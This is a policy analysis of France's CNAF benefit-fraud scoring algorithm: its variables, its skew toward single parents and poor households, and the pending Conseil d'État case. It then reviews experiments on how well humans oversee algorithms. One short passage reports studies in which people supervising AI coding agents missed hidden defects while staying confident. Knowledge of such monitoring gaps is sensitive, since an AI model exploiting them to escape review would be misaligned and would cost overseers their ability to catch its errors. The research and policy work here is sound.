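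One variable in the second model is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the reform. Households may correct the prefilled figures, but if they lower them by 150 euros in at least two quarterly declarations, the model's estimate of their overpayment risk is 2.9 times as high. The CNAF told its committee that such corrections are rare and usually wrong, but accepted that the prefilled data can also contain errors, mostly because information arrives late. A recipient who corrects a real mistake can therefore raise her own risk score, and she can use her payslips to show that she was right only after a controller has asked for them.

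| | 2018 model | Model in use since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | One score | Two scores, combined by time until March 2027 |
| Variables | Withheld | 17 for the months before prefilled declarations, 11 for the months after |
| Single parents among the top 5% of scores | 43% | 43% before prefilling, 40% after |
| Share of the top-scored files not checked within a year | 37% | Still to measure |
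| Source code | Withheld | Published on 15 January 2026 |

The fund left nationality, gender and address out of the new model. It also excluded data on people's behaviour, such as how often they log in to their account or contact the CAF, and the results of earlier checks and disputes. The 2014 version used behavioural data, including the number of days with a web connection and the number of e-mails over 18 months. The associations question whether such variables reflect anything more than chance correlations.

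Disability benefits are missing from the new model for a different reason. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports from the fund's technical document that its statisticians tested them, thinking the law might allow it, and dropped them because they did not predict overpayments well enough. Clubic also reports that receiving the *prime d'activité* or the RSA, the minimum income benefit, still raises the score. The average amount of RSA is a separate variable only in the model for the earlier months, so it will be gone by March 2027. Both models include the number of times a household has moved on and off the RSA.

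The fund tested the first of the new models between April and July 2025. It reported to the committee that, compared with the 2018 model, the new one found more files with a large overpayment and larger overpayments on average. The committee noticed that the groups at the top of the list had barely changed.

### From the list to a check

Each CAF receives lists of high-scoring files in descending order of score. In its defence of 20 January 2026, as quoted by its opponents, the CNAF said that controllers have no direct access to the scores, but in its press kit of the same month it said that they rely on "scores de risque" among other information. Both descriptions may be accurate if controllers see the order of the list but not the scores themselves. In either case, they know that a file near the top has a high score.

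The inspector can leave a file unchecked. According to the press kit, "la décision d'un contrôle reste humaine" (the decision to carry out a check remains human). The kit also mentions other information and practical constraints, such as organising a round of home visits. The fund's public description mentions no way for her to correct a score or change the order of the list. The score itself takes no money from anyone, but once she opens a check, she can ask for documents or visit the home, and the CAF may then demand repayment or pay arrears.

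The fund and the associations disagree about how seriously a check affects the recipient. The fund's lawyers wrote that it only obliges the recipient to answer the controller's questions. The associations reply that a controller on a home visit can read any document in the home, question the neighbours and count the toothbrushes. In observations to the court in October 2025, the Défenseur des droits called a check a source of worry and an intrusion into private life, and rejected the fund's view that it has no significant effect.

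The score may also influence how the controller conducts the check. The sociologist Vincent Dubois, in a study commissioned by the CNAF, found that controllers tend to presume fraud when a file has been selected and to investigate accordingly. One member of staff told him that colleagues felt, perhaps unconsciously, that if they were there, they had to find something. This evidence comes from interviews and doesn't show how common the effect is, but the effect would persist even if staff had full discretion over whether to open each check.

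The best figures on the controllers' freedom concern the 2018 model. The fund gave the court a table of how many recipients in each band of scores it had checked within twelve months:

| Score | Checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

The fund stresses that 37 per cent of those in the top band were not checked, and the ethics working group saw this as a reason to believe that decisions to check are not automatic. The associations stress that the rate of checks rises with the score. They also object that the table mixes different kinds of check and combines CAFs, some of which work further down their lists than others.

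The 37 per cent is weaker evidence of human judgment than it looks. Suppose a CAF lists 100 files and its controllers have time to check 63. If they work from the top until the year ends, 37 files go unchecked without anyone having made a decision about them. If they read all 100 and drop 37 for good reasons, the table shows the same figure. The fund could distinguish these cases by publishing how many files controllers opened and set aside, with their reasons.

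Another figure in the minutes favours the first explanation. Controllers reportedly check the files in the top 1 per cent of scores "almost exhaustively" because the list puts them first. This fits with the 63 per cent only if the band from 0.9 to 1 contains many more files than the top 1 per cent, or if that phrase is an overstatement. If controllers leave out almost none of the files at the top of the list, it is hard to say that they choose among them.

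The working group warned that a court might treat the score as an automated decision, as in SCHUFA, even if a person intervenes. It called the human margin for manoeuvre, or "garantie humaine", a central question. It also recommended emphasising the training of controllers, which it thought gave them better "maîtrise" of the model's effects. "Garantie humaine" comes from health ethics and "maîtrise" from the 1978 act, but the two appear in the same paragraph about controllers, and neither refers there to the statutory duty to explain. The press kit uses "maîtrise" even more loosely, when it describes the fund's "logique maîtrisée" in opening up its data.

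### Whom the ranking selects

The fund says its data-mining tool accounts for less than 1 per cent of the 31.5 million checks in 2024, but about 29 million of those were automatic comparisons of data between public services. The tool accounted for 6.5 per cent, or about 160,000, of the 2.5 million checks that controllers carried out on documents or in person. In 2021 it triggered 254,158 checks. The associations say most of these checks are home visits, and the ethics working group asked the fund for a breakdown.

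In October 2025 the fund's statistics department gave the ethics committee an internal study of the profiles the models select. The study covered all recipients in 2024, so sampling error is not a problem. The figures below come from the associations' pleading, which cites the study page by page.

| Households | Share of all recipients | Share of the top 5% of scores, 2018 model | Share of data-mining checks, 2024 |
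|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Receiving the RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receiving the *prime d'activité* | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Receiving housing benefit | 41% | 63% | 65% |
| Receiving three or more benefits | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| Receiving the allowance for disabled children | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| One adult, of foreign nationality | 8% | 21% | 23% |

Nationality is not a variable in the new model, yet the associations report that almost all these imbalances persist. Removing a characteristic does not remove its effects if other variables, such as income and type of benefit, are correlated with it.

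The figures for single parents show how a ranking can magnify a difference in risk. According to the working group's minutes, 31 per cent of single-parent files contain a long overpayment, against 18 per cent of all files. Since single parents hold 16 per cent of files, they would account for about 28 per cent of long overpayments, close to the 27 per cent that the fund measured for long and large ones. But they received 49 per cent of the data-mining checks, because controllers start with the highest scores, which belong to households that combine several risk factors, as single parents often do.

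Their share of the checks is also the same as their share of the top 1 per cent of scores under the 2018 model, 49 per cent. If controllers often departed from the list because of what they knew about a household, one might expect the two shares to differ. The match suggests that the order of the list largely determines who receives a visit, though it is not proof, since controllers could be departing from the list for reasons unrelated to family situation.

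The more files the CAFs check, the further down the list they go and the smaller the share of checks that fall on single parents. According to the minutes, the working group expected single parents to make up about half of 138,000 checks, or about 69,000, and 40 to 43 per cent of 690,000, or between 276,000 and 297,000. The larger number of checks would still reach about four times as many single parents. The fund intends to use the tool for considerably more than the top 1 per cent.

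The working group largely cleared the fund of direct discrimination, with one reservation about how the model classifies households. The model sorts them into four categories, based on the employment of the main recipient and any partner. This is meant to identify couples in which the partner is declared inactive, because their declarations are often out of date. The group found the categories unintuitive, since 98 per cent of single parents fall into "other situations", whether they work or not. That category covers 68 per cent of recipients and serves as the reference, so it adds nothing to the score. The group recommended that the fund explain or redraw the categories, because misunderstanding could lead to suspicion.

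The committee was more divided about indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The fund argued that its variables follow the rules of the benefits, some of which produce more errors than others. It added that without the tool, controllers might choose files by their own criteria, which could also be biased. The associations' representatives reported complaints from single parents who depend heavily on benefits. Someone pointed out that fairness also concerns people who are never checked because their scores are low, and that no algorithm can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

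This debate is evidence of considerable mastery. The fund can measure its system's effects, explain most of them and discuss them with critics who sit on its committee. It has also kept a model with nearly the same effects as the old one. The fund considers this justified because purely random selection would mean giving up targeting. Knowing a system's effects does not make them lawful, and the duty of mastery does not determine which effects an agency may accept.

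### The case before the Conseil d'État

La Quadrature du Net and fourteen other organisations asked the director of the CNAF to withdraw the system. He did not reply, and his silence became a refusal on 16 September 2024. The organisations applied to the Conseil d'État to annul that refusal, and their application was registered on 15 October 2024 under number 498440. Amnesty International (2024), one of the organisations, published an English text of the application.

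Their main arguments are that the system is disproportionate, breaches Article 22 of the GDPR and discriminates indirectly. In the alternative, they argue that it discriminates directly and has no legal basis. They say that no legitimate aim justifies the imbalances, because people on low incomes make more errors mainly as a result of the State's own complicated rules. They argue that the fund could look for known patterns of serious fraud or choose files at random.

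The CNAF, as quoted by its opponents, argues that the score is not a decision, since a controller decides whether to open a check. It also argues that using the variables is not discrimination, because they are "indispensable" for calculating benefits and establishing the household's situation. The fund admits that the targeting tends "par construction" (by design) to concern poorer households more than better-off ones, but adds that households without any income are less affected. It also disputes the value of its own statistical study as proof. The associations answer that a variable may be needed to calculate someone's benefits without being a fair reason to investigate them.

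The Défenseur des droits supported the associations on the central point. It found that the CNAF had not given enough information to show that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate, and had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. Under French discrimination law, once claimants present facts that suggest discrimination, the other party has to justify itself. The associations have asked the Conseil d'État to refer a question to the CJEU if it doubts that this rule applies to organisations acting without an identified victim.

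The duty of mastery does not apply under either side's theory of Article 22. The CNAF argues that a person makes the decision, which would rule the duty out. The associations argue that the score is a decision under the GDPR that Article 47 cannot authorise, which would make the system unlawful however well the fund mastered it. The duty would apply only if the court treated the score and the decision to check as a single, fully automated administrative decision.

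In that case the fund could explain a score quite well, but its secrecy would count against the fund under the 2018 constitutional ruling. The CNAF has refused to disclose the 2018 model, arguing that this would hinder the search for offences.

Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a January press release from one of the applicants, said that the written phase would close at the end of the month and that the applicants expected a hearing in the spring. In it, Bastien Le Querrec, a lawyer at La Quadrature du Net, argued for a referral to the CJEU so that its answer would apply throughout Europe. A hearing or procedural decision may have gone unnoticed since then, but no judgment or referral in the case appears to have been published, so there is no ruling to cite on whether the CNAF's score is an automated decision.

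### What publishing the code made possible

The associations waited about a year to see any of the code. Le Querrec said in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that they began work around 2022, after groups of claimants reported that the same people kept being checked. The CNAF refused their request for the source code. In December 2022 the CADA, the document-access commission, advised that the current version could stay secret but the old ones could not. In 2023 the CNAF handed over the 2011 and 2014 versions, blacking out some criteria because it still used them. La Quadrature du Net ran simulations on these versions and published its results that November.

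The associations could not do the same with the 2018 model, and their lawyer asked the court to order its production. On 15 January 2026 the fund published the code of the new model, including its variables, coefficients and method of combination. Five days later, the fund still argued for secrecy in its defence, and the associations noted that the defence did not mention the publication. On 28 January La Quadrature du Net requested the 2018 model again because the fund had stopped using it. It had received no answer by its next pleading.

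The fund may have had a better reason for secrecy before, because a household that knew logins counted could in theory log in less often, whereas it cannot easily change the age of its children. Even so, the publication weakens any general claim that checks would stop working if people knew the criteria.

With the new code, a claimants' group can calculate the score of an invented household and see how it changes when one item changes. The group cannot find out how the CNAF arrived at the coefficients, because the training data has not been published. Clubic reports that La Quadrature du Net compared this to a recipe whose ingredients are unknown. Releasing millions of household files would raise privacy problems, so an inspection by the CNIL or a court expert may be the only practical way to check how the coefficients were derived. A recipient who wants to know why a controller visited her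 still needs the data in her own file and the score calculated from it on the relevant date.

The publication also affects the lawsuit. The associations are challenging a refusal from 2024, when the 2018 model was in use. As a last resort, they also argue that the introduction of the 2026 model made the system unlawful. If the court decides it can rule on this argument, it will have the full code of the new model but only partial evidence about the 2018 model, which selected people for eight years.

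### University admissions and local ranking tools

The ministry's spreadsheet for Parcoursup committees records every manual change with a short comment, a feature that would be useful at the CNAF. A university could use this log to report how often its committee departed from the calculated ranking and why. The log would not show how carefully the committee reviewed the applications, because a committee that read every application and agreed with the ranking each time would leave the same log as one that accepted the ranking without reading any.

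Local tools such as the program at Sciences Po Bordeaux provide stronger evidence about design. The school's staff understood the program's rules and had deliberately chosen them. Evidence about whether officials read individual files is patchier, because it mostly comes from visible errors such as the pupil's zero for school results. Correct decisions would not show that officials had read the files.

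### Cameras at the 2024 Olympic Games

The video analysis software authorised for the 2024 Games works under closer supervision, since the act requires an operator to stay in control of it at all times. Its alerts could cover eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, fires, crowd movements and people in forbidden areas. A committee under Christian Vigouroux, a former senior member of the Conseil d'État, evaluated the experiment and reported in early 2025. It found that results varied greatly with the type of event, the place and the position of the cameras. The software detected people in forbidden areas fairly well, and abandoned objects much less well.

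Press accounts of the report gave a figure of 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 62 per cent were false and only 21 were relevant. The other 80 or so were neither false nor useful, perhaps because the bag's owner was standing nearby. An operator who sent staff to every alert would have done so unnecessarily more than nine times in ten.

Human review has a good chance of working here because the operator can compare the alert with the picture and see that the "object" is a bench. A CAF controller can find out whether a high score is wrong only by carrying out the recommended check. This difference comes from the task, and the operator may understand her software no better than the controller understands hers. However, an operator who responds only to alerts will not notice events that the software missed.

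### Systems that outsiders cannot examine

Ducros and colleagues call the CNAF lawsuit exceptional and say that little is otherwise heard in France about challenges to automated decisions. Nearly all their own requests for information failed, which helps to explain why. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, limited to systems that attracted a determined association and agencies that chose to be open. The CNAF may well understand its tool better than most agencies understand theirs, and we cannot tell from the published cases how typical it is.

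The same problem is likely to affect the language models that the State is now introducing. One is a general assistant intended for about a million State staff, and the interior ministry plans another for immigration litigation. The administrative courts have begun to regulate their own use of such models through the charter of December 2025. These tools mostly help officials and judges write, so the result is an ordinary document signed by a person, and Article 47's duty of mastery will rarely apply.

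Drafts written by language models also leave less evidence of human checking than a score does. The CNAF's critics could compare the people at the top of a list with those whom controllers visited. Suppose a prefecture uses a language model to draft its defence of an expulsion order, and the draft overlooks a child's schooling in France. The foreigner's lawyer can point out the omission and the judge can correct it. But nobody outside the prefecture could tell whether the official had checked the draft against the file, or whether the same omission recurred in other cases, unless the ministry kept the drafts and let someone compare them with the final versions.

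## What experiments show about people supervising algorithms

Rules on human control, including Article 47's ban on decisions by machine alone and Article 14 of the AI Act, assume that a person supervising an algorithm will notice its mistakes and correct them. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an official checked a program's output, because they do not know which outputs were wrong. Researchers can test the assumption in an experiment by planting errors and counting how many the participants correct.

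According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, effective oversight depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. These conditions can fail separately, as when an overseer sees an error but has no way to correct it.

### Automation bias, selective adherence and aversion

People with automation bias trust the machine more than their own judgment. They may follow a bad recommendation despite contrary evidence in front of them, or fail to act because the system gave no alert. In the regional grant example, an official might refuse an apprentice with 58 points even though the file contains a rent receipt that the program misread. She might also approve a false application because the program did not flag it.

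Selective adherence means following an algorithm's output when it fits one's own view and disregarding it otherwise. An official who suspects that apprentices from one district exaggerate their rent may accept every low score from that district and question the high ones. In the region's log, her overrides would look like independent judgment, and her approval rate would not be close to 100 per cent, which is the Conseil d'État's warning sign.

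Some people instead trust algorithms too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of university admissions, cites early experiments on "algorithm aversion", in which people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still outperformed the human alternative. In other early experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. A reviewer can therefore trust an algorithm too much in some cases and too little in others.

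### Green's review of 41 policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty, all enacted or proposed laws, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen emphasise the decision-maker's discretion, and ten of these concern American risk scores for criminal justice and child protection. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, which French lawyers would call *intervention humaine*.

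Green lists the French act of 2018 among the laws that restrict "solely" automated decisions, and among seven that do not expressly give people a right to human intervention after such a decision. For administrative decisions, Article 47 relies on the administrative appeal instead.

Green argues that an agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal human step, and that a right to human intervention afterwards puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Discretion, he argues, helps only if people know when to use it, and he cites evidence that they often do not. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly departed from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants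 more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Policies that require "meaningful" human oversight expect reviewers to be able to override the algorithm, understand it and weigh other information. Green argues that even these conditions do not ensure good review. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

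He also thinks that these policies make it easier for agencies to adopt bad systems and then blame front-line staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The Défenseur des droits similarly describes French officials as moral shock absorbers.

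Green selected his policy documents by a stated method, but he summarised the experiments narratively, and many of those experiments involved lay people or American courts. He also mentions a study of a child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. His evidence was strong enough to shift the burden of proof to those who rely on human review, but it did not show that review always fails.

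### Professionals who had the answer in front of them

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical pieces of student work with a deliberately inaccurate score. They varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether its label attributed it to a person or to AI. According to Silicon Canals, a technology news site, the participants were 1,339 serving teachers in Greece, and one exercise worth eight points carried a score of five. The teachers could see which parts of the answer were correct, so they could have calculated the right mark.

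The researchers measured the distance between each teacher's revised mark and the objective one. When the score was too harsh, this distance was 22 per cent larger if the score was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. For example, if teachers left a colleague's harsh score one point below the right mark on average, they would leave an AI's score 1.22 points below it. Only the label differed, so the quality of the advice cannot explain the gap. But the exercise was a written scenario, and a teacher who knows the pupil might check the score more carefully. One of the researchers said, in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

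Physicians did no better at catching planted errors in two experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026). They had to decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The treatment was moderately and equally effective for both groups in the first experiment and did not work at all in the second. In both, the physicians trusted the classification and did not use the information that contradicted it. In the second, they also did not notice that the treatment was useless. They had no experience with the treatment, so the results may overstate how much they would rely on the AI with a familiar drug.

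Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions and their own information as statistically independent. Their performance did improve when they had information about the case that the AI lacked.

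The physicians followed the AI while the radiologists underused it, so it is hard to state a general rate of automation bias. The rate depends on the task, the quality of the advice and what else the person can see, and perhaps on familiarity with the software. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a risk analysis rather than an experiment, examines Avola, a tool that supports benefits caseworkers. It suggests that caseworkers may rely on Avola too much because it seems simply to implement the law. If so, officials could scrutinize the plain income-ceiling program less than they would a neural network.

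Reviewers' sense of control is a poor measure of how well they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with a similar result. A new interface helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

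The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by researchers at French and Italian universities. When people had access to AI advice, the share willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44 to 3 per cent. Accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent, while confidence rose from 30 to 76 per cent, and paying people for correct answers barely helped. Accuracy could fall that far only because much of the advice was wrong, so the figures show the effect of bad advice, not of AI advice in general. The participants were also not officials deciding cases.

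### The European Commission's experiment on discrimination

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an "applicant" would perform. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and the "fair" ones did not.

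In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair system's recommendations, and a third saw the generic system's. The researchers told users which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had added more sums or repaid more money.

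Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Without either system, they favoured women over men. This difference disappeared when they used the fair system. When they used the generic system, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The fair system did not remove their nationality bias.

Yet the professionals did not follow the recommendations very closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system, and those who had a system earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even a group that resists an algorithm in most cases can shift its choices in the direction of the algorithm's bias.

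The evidence on selective adherence is less clear than Gaudeul and colleagues suggest. They conclude that participants overrode the fair system in favour of the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic system more often when it shared their preferences. But their regressions show that personal preferences influenced choices just as much among people who had no AI, so the systems neither weakened nor strengthened that influence.

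The experiment is a limited guide to French administration. The applicants' work was doing sums, the stakes were a few euros, and the professionals came from the private sector. They could see only six characteristics of each applicant and could not ask for documents. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. A benefits official with clear instructions and the whole file might do better. The European Commission (2025) nevertheless concluded in its own summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

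### When a person adds something

The best counter-evidence comes from child protection, where staff decide which reports of possible harm to investigate. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which staff made some decisions with an algorithm's help and others without it. Without the algorithm, they investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for other children. Their decisions were more efficient and more equitable when they had its help.

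Staff using the algorithm also produced smaller disparities by race, gender and social background than the algorithm would have alone. The researchers observed staff decisions with and without the tool, but had to calculate what the algorithm alone would have decided. Some differences, including those in health, were not statistically significant. Still, the experiment is more relevant to a CAF or a prefecture than an arithmetic game is, because it involved real decisions by public child protection staff.

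Together with the radiology results, this suggests that review is most useful when the reviewer has information that the program lacks, such as an applicant's letter explaining that 200 euros of her income was a one-off reimbursement. An official who sees only the 1,040 euros and the ceiling can only confirm the program's comparison or make a mistake.

### The arithmetic of reviewing every file

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones (20) and leaves 30. She also wrongly overturns 4 per cent of the 950 right ones (38). After her review, 68 decisions are wrong, 18 more than without it. The 40 and 4 per cent rates are invented for illustration, and a better reviewer would change the result, as the table shows.

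| Wrong recommendations she corrects | Wrong ones left | Right ones she overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 60% | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| 80% | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| 100% | 0 | 38 | 38 |

The reviewer would have to catch more than 76 per cent of the errors for her corrections to outnumber her own 38 mistakes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the American food assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors they review. That assumption concerns a different task, in which the AI points staff to a specific problem, but even at 80 per cent this reviewer would remove a net total of only two errors per thousand files.

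Whether review reduces errors depends on how accurate the algorithm is. With 950 right recommendations for every 50 wrong ones, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. In the example she is 10 times as likely. If the algorithm were wrong in 200 cases out of 1,000, she would need to be only more than four times as likely, and the same reviewer would cut the errors from 200 to 152. Human review therefore helps most with poor algorithms. Green argues that an agency should improve such an algorithm or stop using it.

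A total error count doesn't show how serious each error is. Wrongly refusing an apprentice 800 euros may do more harm than wrongly paying someone else the same sum, so a region might accept more errors in total if human review prevented wrongful refusals. It would have to decide this openly and check that its reviewers' overrides favoured the people it meant to protect.

Time pressure makes careful review harder. An official with 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes per file without a break. She has to open the file, read the documents, compare them with the recommendation and, if she disagrees, write down why. Agreeing is quicker, so she is under pressure to approve. At the same pace, one person would need 74 working days for the 14,777 applications that Paris I received for its law degree in 2018. People may also make less effort when a system is confident. In an online fact-checking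 experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants worked less when the AI's prediction was confident, although they also gave its predictions too little weight.

### A reviewer for each file, or tests of the whole system

Reviewing 1,000 files at 2.4 minutes each takes 40 hours. In the same time, an agency could draw 100 files at random and spend 24 minutes on each. If 5 per cent of all recommendations are wrong, it would expect to find about five errors. If they all came from the program's treatment of one-off reimbursements, the agency could correct the rule and reopen every case it affected, including those outside the sample. If the errors were unrelated, correcting those five would leave about 45 in place. A random sample of 100 would also have about a four in five chance of missing a fault that affects only two of the 1,000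 files.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports control at the level of the system. The generic system discriminated even though professionals could override it, whereas leaving gender out of the model changed what the whole group did. Removing nationality did not remove the bias about nationality, however, because the reviewers had their own biases. An agency that tests only its software would miss those biases, so it also needs to test the decisions officials make with the software.

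Green's proposal includes such tests. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and give evidence that any planned human review works. Developers would test the system first with lay people, then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring after launch. Some uses would stay forbidden however accurate the algorithm was.

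The algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A tested program could apply an income ceiling largely alone. A person would decide alone where discretion matters and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would decide without the algorithm unless experiments showed that it improved their decisions.

This is more demanding than the Conseil constitutionnel's requirement that the data controller validate changes to the algorithm's rules, which does not cover how staff use the results. Green's approach also lacks the kind of proof he asks of others, since none of the experiments above compares an agency that follows his procedure with one that relies on individual reviewers. An elected council might approve a poor system as readily as an official approves a poor score. The evidence against relying on a reviewer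 for each file is stronger than the evidence that testing by institutions will catch the errors reviewers miss.

A person and an algorithm together may work better than either alone if the person reviews the files most likely to contain errors. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants appeal, and 25 of them have received wrong decisions. The same reviewer corrects 10 of these and wrongly overturns 3 of the 75 right ones, which leaves 43 errors instead of 50. She also has ten times as long for each file as she would if she reviewed all 1,000. But the other 25 people with wrong decisions never appealed, and nobody appeals against an error in their own favour.

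Appeals work this way only if people know enough to contest a decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on human oversight focuses too much on the professional's judgment and should also examine whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. The French duty of mastery is useful because an explanation can give that person a reason to appeal, and the appeal can give the official information the program lacked.

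### The missing French experiments

None of these experiments took place inside a French administration. The nearest French evidence is user feedback. In a June 2026 report on AI in public administration, written with two other inspectorates, the social affairs inspectorate (IGAS, 2026) describes gains in time and quality as "already confirmed by feedback", particularly for coding and document management. User feedback can show that a tool saves time, but not how many errors the users failed to notice.

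A French agency could run a simple, inexpensive test. The region could take 100 old grant applications, carefully establish the correct outcome of each, put wrong scores on 20 of them, and have its officials review them all at their normal pace. At 2.4 minutes a file, each official would need four hours. The region would learn how many of the 20 errors each official corrected and how many of the 80 correct scores they overturned, and could redo the calculation above with real rates. Officials who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the results would somewhat overstate their normal accuracy.

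Such a test requires a correct answer, which a committee ranking university applicants does not have. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* offers another measure, which is whether a different score leads to a different decision for the same person. A university could show the same application to two groups of committee members with different calculated scores. It could then compare the groups' marks to see how much the score influenced them, even though nobody could say which mark was right.
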